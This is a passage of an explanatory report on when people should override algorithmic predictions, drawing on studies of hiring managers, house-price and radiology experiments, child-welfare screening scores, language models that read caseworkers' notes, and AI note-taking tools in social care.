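where $h$ is the number hired, $u$ is the number not hired, and the subscripts stand for green, yellow and red.

Suppose five green applicants, four yellow and one red compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow is hired over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The most exceptions the manager could have made is 17, by hiring the red and two yellows, so the exception rate is 3 out of 17, or 18 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent.

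Managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed about 6 percent less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers overrode the test only when they knew something useful, those who did it more often should have made better hires, so the researchers conclude that managers often override it because of bias or mistakes.

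Hoffman and colleagues examined several other explanations. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which is evidence against the idea that they accepted shorter stays in return for faster work. The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The result held in the subset of groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

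They also compared exceptions with applicants whom the manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 percent, and too uncertain to mean much. These comparisons leave out passed-over applicants who were never hired, and those applicants may have been weaker than the ones the manager hired later.

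The study is good evidence that many managers used too much discretion, but weaker evidence that they should have had none. A manager might make two good exceptions a year for applicants with outstanding references and ten bad ones on a hunch. Comparing managers who make more exceptions with those who make fewer could show the damage from the hunches, but not that the two exceptions based on references were wrong.

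In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a later study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that people could put in less effort when their AI's advice was better. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. An employer that improves its model may therefore lose some of the private information its recruiters would otherwise have looked for.

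### Deciding who should have discretion

More freedom to depart from the model helped Credit2B's suppliers, but more frequent overrides by hiring managers were associated with worse hires. The suppliers dealt with their customers repeatedly and saw whether they paid. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn that their impressions were wrong.

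Hoffman and colleagues expect private impressions to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals contributed valuable information missing from applicants' CVs and other measurable facts.

Even within one job, a few decision-makers can recognise when to override a model and do better than it, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who see a warning that the model is unsure about an applicant. A lender who overrides the model to reject the applicant may know something important, but may also be prejudiced or dislike uncertainty. A lender who overrides it to accept the applicant may be correcting for a lack of data on similar people.

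A lender can see whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected applicants would have, a problem known as selective labels. A prejudiced officer can therefore keep turning away good borrowers unnoticed. Since the lender can check approvals, it could let officers approve some applicants the model would reject, and give more of this discretion to officers whose borrowers repay. It would also have to watch for favouritism and pressure to meet targets, which lead officers to approve bad loans.

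Officers at the Chinese company each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, so such a record could build up quickly. A hotline supervisor's record would take much longer to judge.

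## Experiments on telling people what the model cannot see

An agency that can't tell which staff are good at overriding a score could try to help all of them improve. It could do this at little cost by telling them what information the model lacks. Allegheny County's hotline workers did not know which facts their score used, and one wrongly believed that it ignored the allegation. If workers knew that the score included the type of allegation but not details such as a bruise or a man at the gate, they might concentrate on the details that only they had.

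### Prompts about hidden features of a house

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 664 Americans who predicted house prices with a model's help. The researchers chose houses because many people have some experience judging what a home is worth.

For each house, participants saw eight facts and the model's predicted price. The model used only five of these facts because the researchers had withheld the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This lowered its accuracy from 81 to 70 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from withholding the rating and the number of bathrooms. The type of heating also helps predict prices, but the five facts the model used already provided most of the same information.

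Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the actual sale price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompt. A second read a message at the start listing the three facts the model lacked. A third read that message at the start and again beside every house, with the three facts highlighted.

| Prompts | How much closer participants came to the sale price than the model did, on average |
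|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 |

All three groups did better than the model, but neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy. Everyone had the model's help, so the experiment can't show whether participants did better than they would have alone.

The repeated prompts did change how people reached their predictions. The researchers measured how well the model's price and the three hidden facts together explained each participant's predictions. With repeated prompts, the unexplained variation fell by almost half. This change came entirely from the 172 participants who said they had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. With repeated prompts, these participants more often started from the model's price and adjusted it for the hidden facts. Without them, they relied more on their own reading of all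 the facts. One of them, who had seen the message only at the start, ignored the model because they knew it lacked information.

The other 492 participants gave more weight to the rating when they had repeated prompts. The single prompt made their predictions slightly worse, although this effect was barely statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single prompt made participants distrust the model without helping them correct it, and that repeated prompts limited their distrust to three facts.

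The prompts may have failed to improve accuracy because participants hardly needed them. Across all three groups, 80 percent of participants wrote that they had used at least one of the facts hidden from the model. With only eight facts to read and immediate feedback, they could work out for themselves that bathrooms and finish mattered. Hotline workers have hundreds of facts to consider and seldom learn what happened to a child, so prompts might be more useful to them.

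But the same lack of feedback would make bad adjustments harder to correct. During practice, less experienced participants who had received a prompt tried to use the type of heating as well, and apparently stopped once they saw from the sale prices that it didn't help. A hotline worker could make a similar mistake with a caller's remark that the police have visited a family before. It seems like something only the worker knows, but the model may already have it, and nobody would correct a worker who counted it twice.

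### Withholding information from the model

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, varied whether people had information that the model lacked. Their 101 participants estimated the listing prices of 15 houses, first alone and then by adjusting an AI model's estimate. Everyone saw the address, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model also used. About half also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have.

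| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participants with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

When participants had photographs, they and the AI performed better together than either did alone. Without photographs, their small improvement on the AI alone was not statistically significant. All participants judged the same 15 houses, so the result might differ for other houses.

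The photographs reduced participants' own errors by about $51,000 but the joint error by only about $12,000. One reason is that the AI already made up for some of the mistakes people made without a photograph. Participants also combined their own estimates with the AI's imperfectly. If they had always chosen the closer of the two estimates for each house, the average error with photographs would have been $101,110. Participants with photographs achieved 45 percent of the possible gain, compared with 34 percent in the group without photographs, but they made other estimates worse, which offset nearly half of what they had gained.

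In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues changed the model and gave people no extra information. Participants identified objects in distorted images with help from either an ordinary AI model or a complementary one, trained to do well on images that people found difficult. The researchers chose 15 images on which the two models were equally accurate, each being wrong 26.7 percent of the time on its own. Participants were wrong 24.7 percent of the time with the ordinary model and 14.6 percent with the complementary one. On the full set of test images, however, the complementary model alone had a higher error rate than the ordinary one, 33.8 percent compared with 26.7 percent. An agency that wanted such a model might therefore have to accept a lower AUC.

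Professionals can also fail to benefit from a good model when they have valuable information of their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions based only on the X-ray, or both.

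Clinical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its predictions improved diagnoses when it was confident but worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but that mistake alone could not have made their diagnoses worse than they were without the AI. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image.

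Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Simulations by Rastogi and colleagues suggest that shared information also matters when a computer optimally combines human and model predictions. As the human and the model shared more information, less of the gain came from blending their predictions of the same case and more came from relying on the human for some cases and the model for others.

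### Adjusting only for private information

Many people waste what they know by averaging their own estimate with the model's, using the same weights every time. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this habit naïve advice weighting.

Suppose a model values two houses at $200,000 each. A buyer knows that the first has a leaking roof, which is not in the model's data, and correctly estimates its value at $160,000. The buyer has no extra information about the second but guesses $180,000. Averaging the buyer's and the model's estimates gives $180,000 for the first house and $190,000 for the second. The buyer should have used $160,000 for the first and, if the model is usually more accurate for ordinary houses, $200,000 for the second. Averaging gives the model too much weight when the buyer has useful private information and too little when the buyer has none.

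In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve advice weighting, or averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's, increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25 percent, even though they could not see how it used them. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34 percent.

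These results are more encouraging than those from the experiment with hidden house features. The difference may depend on how much people can discover without help. Holstein and colleagues' participants had already learned to adjust for the most useful hidden facts, so listing those facts added little.

A hotline would advise staff to start from the score and ask only what the call adds to it. The screen could also highlight facts in the records that they tend to overlook. The measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* could help developers choose which facts to highlight, because it estimates how much each piece of information adds to what people's decisions already reflect.

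But starting from the score makes sense only if the score predicts roughly the right thing. The girl with the bruise might have a low score because courts in her county seldom remove children from families like hers. A worker who raised that score because of the bruise could still underestimate the danger.

### Training without a correct answer

Some training programmes teach people when to trust an AI by showing them its mistakes. MIT News describes one in which people look for traffic lights in blurry photographs. Software identifies a type of image that causes trouble and writes a rule, such as ignoring the AI when the photograph shows a highway at night. Trainees then practise on examples. If they get one wrong, they see the correct answer and how often people and the AI are right about similar images.

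A county can't copy this method directly because it has no definitive record of which children were in danger. It could use foster care placements instead, but then it would be training staff to predict placements.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different aim for training, "critical use", which it defines as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. This standard concerns how someone reaches a decision, so a trainer can apply it without knowing the true outcome. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how the researchers involved Allegheny County's hotline workers in designing training materials, including the goals and measures of success.

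In a randomised online experiment, people new to child maltreatment screening practised using an AI's predictions on a quick series of cases. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they used the written account of each case, which the AI did not have, to decide when to rely on its predictions.

This is encouraging evidence that a short course can teach people to use information outside the model. It does not show that the trainees' decisions became better for children. Experienced workers may share a mistaken belief, such as that a long file always means danger, and trainees who learned to disagree with the AI as those workers do would learn that belief too. Holstein and colleagues raise a related worry about prompts that remind doctors to consider a patient's emotional state. How well a doctor reads that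 state may depend on whether doctor and patient share a cultural background, so the prompts could give biased judgements more influence.

### How far laboratory results apply to a hotline

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of many experiments on people working with AI. They looked for what they call synergy, which Ferrario and colleagues treat as another name for complementary performance. Hemmer and colleagues, citing the meta-analysis and earlier research, write that people generally do better with a high-performing AI than without it, but that in the vast majority of cases they still do worse than the AI alone.

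Most laboratory tasks differ from hotline work in ways that favour the AI, so this result doesn't by itself justify an agency letting the score decide. Guerdan and colleagues found that only a small fraction of studies examine problems with the recorded label, such as errors in it or past decisions that affected it. They also note that few experiments have tested what happens when people and models have different information. If the experiments in the meta-analysis were similar, most of their participants had no information that the model lacked.

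The two house-price experiments gave people private information but avoided the other difficulties, because participants were trying to predict the recorded price itself and their predictions could not change it. An experiment at a hotline that treated the recorded outcome as the truth could reach the opposite of the right conclusion.

A hypothetical experiment uses 20 past reports with low scores. None of the children entered foster care. In four cases, the caller described serious danger and the child came to harm, but relatives took the child in, so the county has no placement on file. One participant follows the score and closes all 20 reports. Another considers what the callers said and screens in those four.

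| Participant | Accuracy measured against placement | Accuracy measured against harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closes all 20 reports | 100% | 80% |
| Screens in the four dangerous cases | 80% | 100% |

Suppose a prompt about the model's missing information makes the first participant behave like the second. A researcher who measured accuracy against placement would report that the prompt had reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points, when true accuracy had increased by 20 points.

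Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, warn that researchers may label such correct decisions "under-reliance" on the AI and design training or displays to discourage them. Researchers could also make the opposite error. If a court removed a child from a poor but safe home, they would count a participant who agreed with the model's high score as relying on it appropriately.

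A better laboratory experiment would deliberately make the proxy differ from the target. It could adapt the hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), in which participants see each applicant's role, the algorithm has the applicant's personality type, and the two together indicate whether the applicant is good at the job. Researchers could train the algorithm on invented supervisors' reviews that undervalue good applicants in certain roles, and pay participants for hiring people who are actually good. Because the researchers would know every applicant's true ability and flawed review, they could measure whether a prompt helped participants correct the algorithm or only made them ignore it.

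Such a game would still not test how well workers interpret a frightened caller. To study that, researchers could give experienced workers pairs of reports with identical records and scores but different calls, one alarming and one reassuring. Workers who use the call should respond differently to the two reports. This would test whether a prompt changes how much attention they pay to the call, without treating foster care placement as the true outcome. Researchers could also ask each worker to estimate the probability of harm separately from deciding whether to investigate. This would help separate differences in how much danger workers see from differences in when they think an investigation is justified.

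Only a field trial could show whether listing what the score leaves out makes children safer. A county could randomise whether the screen shows the list and then compare hospital visits, as Grimon and Mills did for the score itself. Their main result only just reached statistical significance with 4,681 children. The list would probably change decisions less than the score did, so the trial would need many more children, and probably several counties.

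## Models that read case notes

An agency that knows what its score leaves out could give the model some of that information instead of reminding staff about it. Most screening models use only structured records, such as dates, counts and yes-or-no facts. Large language models can also process ordinary prose, including a hotline worker's account of a call and a caseworker's notes on a visit. Giving a model this text moves information from Z, which only people have, to X, which the model receives.

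A model that had the teacher's call could take the girl's bruise into account, which would narrow the gap in information, but the outcome it predicts would still differ from the real goal.

Which text the model gets also matters. The studies below used notes about earlier contacts with a family or client, which may miss what has changed since. For example, they might describe a girl's home last spring but not the man who now waits at the school gate.

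### Foster care predictions with notes added

For *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million notes from an unnamed American county. An average case had 128 notes of about 157 words each. That is roughly 20,000 words, far more than a hotline team could read in a few minutes.

The researchers started with the 818 structured facts used in an early version of the county's screening model, which predicted foster care within two years. For each child on a report, they added notes from the previous year that mentioned the child's first name. Their most accurate model used the frequency of 1,000 words that an earlier step had linked to being placed or not placed in foster care. RoBERTa, an early neural language model, was less accurate.

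Only 4,133 of the 14,417 test cases had notes. In the table, "flagged" means a case's score was in the top quarter of all scores.

| Test cases | Information used | AUC | Placed children not flagged | Other children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Structured records | 0.758 | 44.0% | 19.6% |
| All | Records and notes | 0.763 | 43.6% | 19.5% |
| Cases with notes | Structured records | 0.698 | 40.5% | 31.8% |
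| Cases with notes | Records and notes | 0.719 | 29.8% | 40.3% |

Among children with notes, the new model missed fewer of those who later entered foster care, but it raised more false alarms. Having notes tended to raise a child's score, whether or not a placement followed. Since the model always flagged a quarter of the cases, flagging more children with notes meant flagging fewer without them. It must therefore have missed more placements among children without notes, which is why the overall results barely changed.

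The model's predictions therefore partly reflected whether the agency had recently been in touch with the family. A child without notes may be safe, but may also have just moved to the county or belong to a family that officials rarely see.

Field and colleagues found no evidence that notes increased racial disparities overall. The gap between the shares of Black and white children flagged fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Among children with notes, however, the gap in false alarm rates grew from 2.7 to 6.2 points, with the higher rate for Black children. The model also became better at finding Black children who later entered care than white children who did. All these error rates are measured against placement, which the researchers warn may itself reflect racial bias.

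Notes about Black families also used "whooped" more often than other notes, which were more likely to use words such as "spanked". Workers often repeat the words of the people they interview, so a model that relies on individual words could assign different risks to the same act.

### Housing predictions with notes added

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on records from a charity that helps people living on the street. The data covered 471 clients whom outreach workers saw at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing.

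The researchers used publicly downloadable Llama models with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some versions also received a language model's summary of the client's earlier notes. The researchers compared the Llama models with a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy without note summaries | Accuracy with note summaries |
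|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | Not tested |
| Smaller Llama model, not trained on these records | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| Larger Llama model, not trained on these records | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Larger Llama model, trained on these records | 70.2% | 68.6% |

Summaries helped the untrained models but not the trained one. Even the smaller untrained model improved more when the prompt highlighted one structured fact, the best housing the client had reached before 2019. This raised its accuracy to 61.5 percent without any notes.

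The summaries appeared to make the trained model fairer. Lee and colleagues measured how often it correctly identified clients at each housing level, and compared the rate for each racial and gender group with the overall rate. Summaries reduced the average difference from 7.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the largest from 20.9 to 9.7. The paper's abstract says that training with summaries can improve both accuracy and fairness. The model trained with summaries did better than the random forest on both, but the same language model was slightly more accurate without summaries.

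These differences are based on very few people. The test set was 15 percent of the data, or about 71 clients, so the drop from 70.2 to 68.6 percent amounts to about one person. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, which leaves around 14 women spread over four housing levels. The largest group difference for the trained model with summaries rose to 47 points when the researchers also highlighted earlier housing. The study is therefore weak evidence that notes make predictions fairer.

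*Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025), which also used street outreach notes, describes them as probably only weakly informative about housing placement. Its estimates from structured data were about as good as those from language models. Placement depends partly on vacancies and landlords, which a note about a conversation on the street may not mention.

Language models do not reliably predict better in other settings either. Zhang and Coston cite a 2024 study in which language models generally did worse at predicting reoffending than both traditional models and people.

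### Following a family's progress

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had discouraging results but used much simpler methods. It compared how well standard risk questionnaires and topics extracted from caseworkers' notes predicted whether 277 families in the American Midwest would be reunited with their children. The best questionnaire model identified 16.7 percent of the families who were not reunited, and the best topic model identified 35.7 percent. The published rates imply that the questionnaire model identified one family out of six and the topic model five out of fourteen.

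A topic model finds words that tend to occur in the same documents and ignores word order. It can't distinguish "the father hit the mother" from "the mother hit the father", so its failure is weak evidence of what a modern language model could learn from the same notes.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a different task at a large Canadian child welfare agency. Most families there have a service plan that lists activities, such as learning to control anger. The model had to identify whether each case note showed work on an activity in the plan. The agency hoped this would help explain why some cases stayed open so long.

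The researchers tested a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because they could run it without sending sensitive data to an outside company. One of them read and labelled all 6,031 notes for 100 families. The model's labels matched the researcher's on 80 percent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 percent in the longest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for the shortest cases and 0.47 for the longest. In cases lasting about eight months to a year, kappa was only 0.40, and the model marked 47 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant.

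A larger or better-informed model could probably avoid some of these errors. This one did not recognize a hospital's initials or the term "Form 1" as references to mental health care. It also had trouble identifying which parent a note described, because the researchers had removed the names.

Other errors had less to do with reading ability. One plan said the agency would get separated parents to work with a family mediator. The caseworker reluctantly mediated between them instead, and even the agency's staff had to discuss whether this counted as work on the plan.

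Plans also went out of date. If a plan calls for a father to improve his relationship with his child and a court then puts him under house arrest, later notes will be about more urgent problems. A model that read those notes without error would report that they do not match the plan. But the plan is only a proxy for what the family needs, and by then it may be a poor one.

### Notes as the worker's account

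Caseworkers usually write notes for purposes other than prediction. In the Midwestern agency that Moon and colleagues studied in 2024, notes were used to support recommendations to the district attorney's office, hold workers accountable and list the services a family had received. Notes can also be used as evidence in legal proceedings, according to *The Accuracy Trap* (2026). A worker who expects a lawyer to read a note has reason to include facts that justify a decision and leave out a vague suspicion.

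Notes often contain more context than forms. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) found that the risks described in notes differed significantly from the ratings workers entered on a risk form. Caseworkers supply both, so either could be more accurate.

A case note written in a neutral tone still reflects the worker's view. Suppose a mother says little during a visit because she is afraid of losing her children, and the worker writes that she "avoided questions about the bruise". A model trained on past notes might raise the family's score because of that phrase. A supervisor who then hears the worker's concern and sees a high score could count the same impression twice.

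Giving a model case notes therefore increases its information overlap with the worker who wrote them, which makes its second opinion less valuable to that worker. The notes can still make the model useful to a worker who takes over the case, since that worker has not made the earlier visits and may not have time to read 20,000 words. The model could point out an old injury that the new worker would have missed. To get an independent opinion as well, an agency could show staff one score based on notes and another based only on structured records. If the score based on notes were much higher, staff would know to check the notes.

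Workers may also write differently once they know a model will read their notes. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers adjusted an algorithm's scores so that foster parents would be paid more and keep the children in their care. A worker who wanted a family to get help could similarly learn which phrases raise a score.

### What a note-reading model still lacks

A model that reads case notes may miss things a worker remembers but didn't write down, such as a child's frightened look. It may also miss recent changes, such as a violent partner who moved in after the last note. A family reported for the first time may have no notes at all. An account of the new call would fill some of these gaps, but it would still depend on what the caller noticed and what the hotline worker typed.

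Better information also does not fix a model trained to predict the wrong outcome. If courts placed children only because of their family history, a model trained on placements would give no weight to notes about present danger. Notes could even make a model worse at identifying children in danger, because they record what the agency is planning. Suppose the notes on ten children mention that a lawyer is preparing a request for removal, and eight of them enter foster care. The notes on ten others describe unexplained injuries but no legal action, and one of them enters foster care. A model trained on placement would rank the first group far above the second. Its AUC would rise because notes about legal action help predict placement, even if the second group were in more danger.

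Developers could instead use case notes to measure outcomes. A language model would find relevant passages, and experts would use them to judge whether a child came to harm. The choice of prediction target would still need careful review, because language models often choose the wrong one when they write prediction code without guidance.

### Summaries and drafted notes

Many agencies are adopting language models for paperwork rather than prediction. Dozens of local authorities in England are piloting tools that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026). The government encouraged wider use of AI in social care in *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026).

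These tools affect what a decision-maker sees without giving a family a score, and they can add useful information. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a note-drafting tool to four South Korean social workers who cared for older people at home. Over two weeks, the workers found that it picked up information they had missed during interviews. This matters because social work records help determine who is eligible for support.

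These models can also add mistakes. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that summarised 40 recordings of real care in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained useful information but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. The study does not show how often such errors would change a resident's care.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the British campaign group CARE, reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have entered official records. Even when a tool is usually right, many of its warnings can be false. Suppose people mention suicidal thoughts in 50 of 1,000 meetings, and a tool records 45 of these but also invents a warning in 2 percent of the other 950. Then 19 of its 64 warnings, or about 30 percent, would be false.

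Summaries can also leave out information, and may leave out more for some groups than others. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research led by Sam Rickman on AI-generated summaries of care notes. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, while similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or played down. A manager who read only the summaries might give women less help without knowing that some of their needs had been left out.

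Tools that search notes for particular facts can have the same fault. Field and colleagues tested software that finds people's names in case notes. A worker might use it to look for relatives who could take in a child. One common program found 61 percent of Black clients' first names and 73 percent of white clients'. The best program found 96 percent of Black clients' and 98 percent of white clients', so choosing better software removed most of the gap.

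The usual safeguard is for the social worker to check each draft. A worker who was at the meeting can notice an invented remark, but is less likely to notice that the draft omits something they have also forgotten. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* cites a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that social workers take full responsibility for these tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the same report's description of current evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

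Measuring the time saved cannot show whether staff make better decisions. An agency could give some experienced workers the full notes on a set of past cases and give others only the summaries, then compare their decisions and the dangers they identified. Where the two groups differed, reviewers could check the original notes to see whether the summary had dropped something important or helped its readers find something the others had missed. For notes drafted by the tool, reviewers would need the recording of the meeting, because the written record would already contain the tool's errors.
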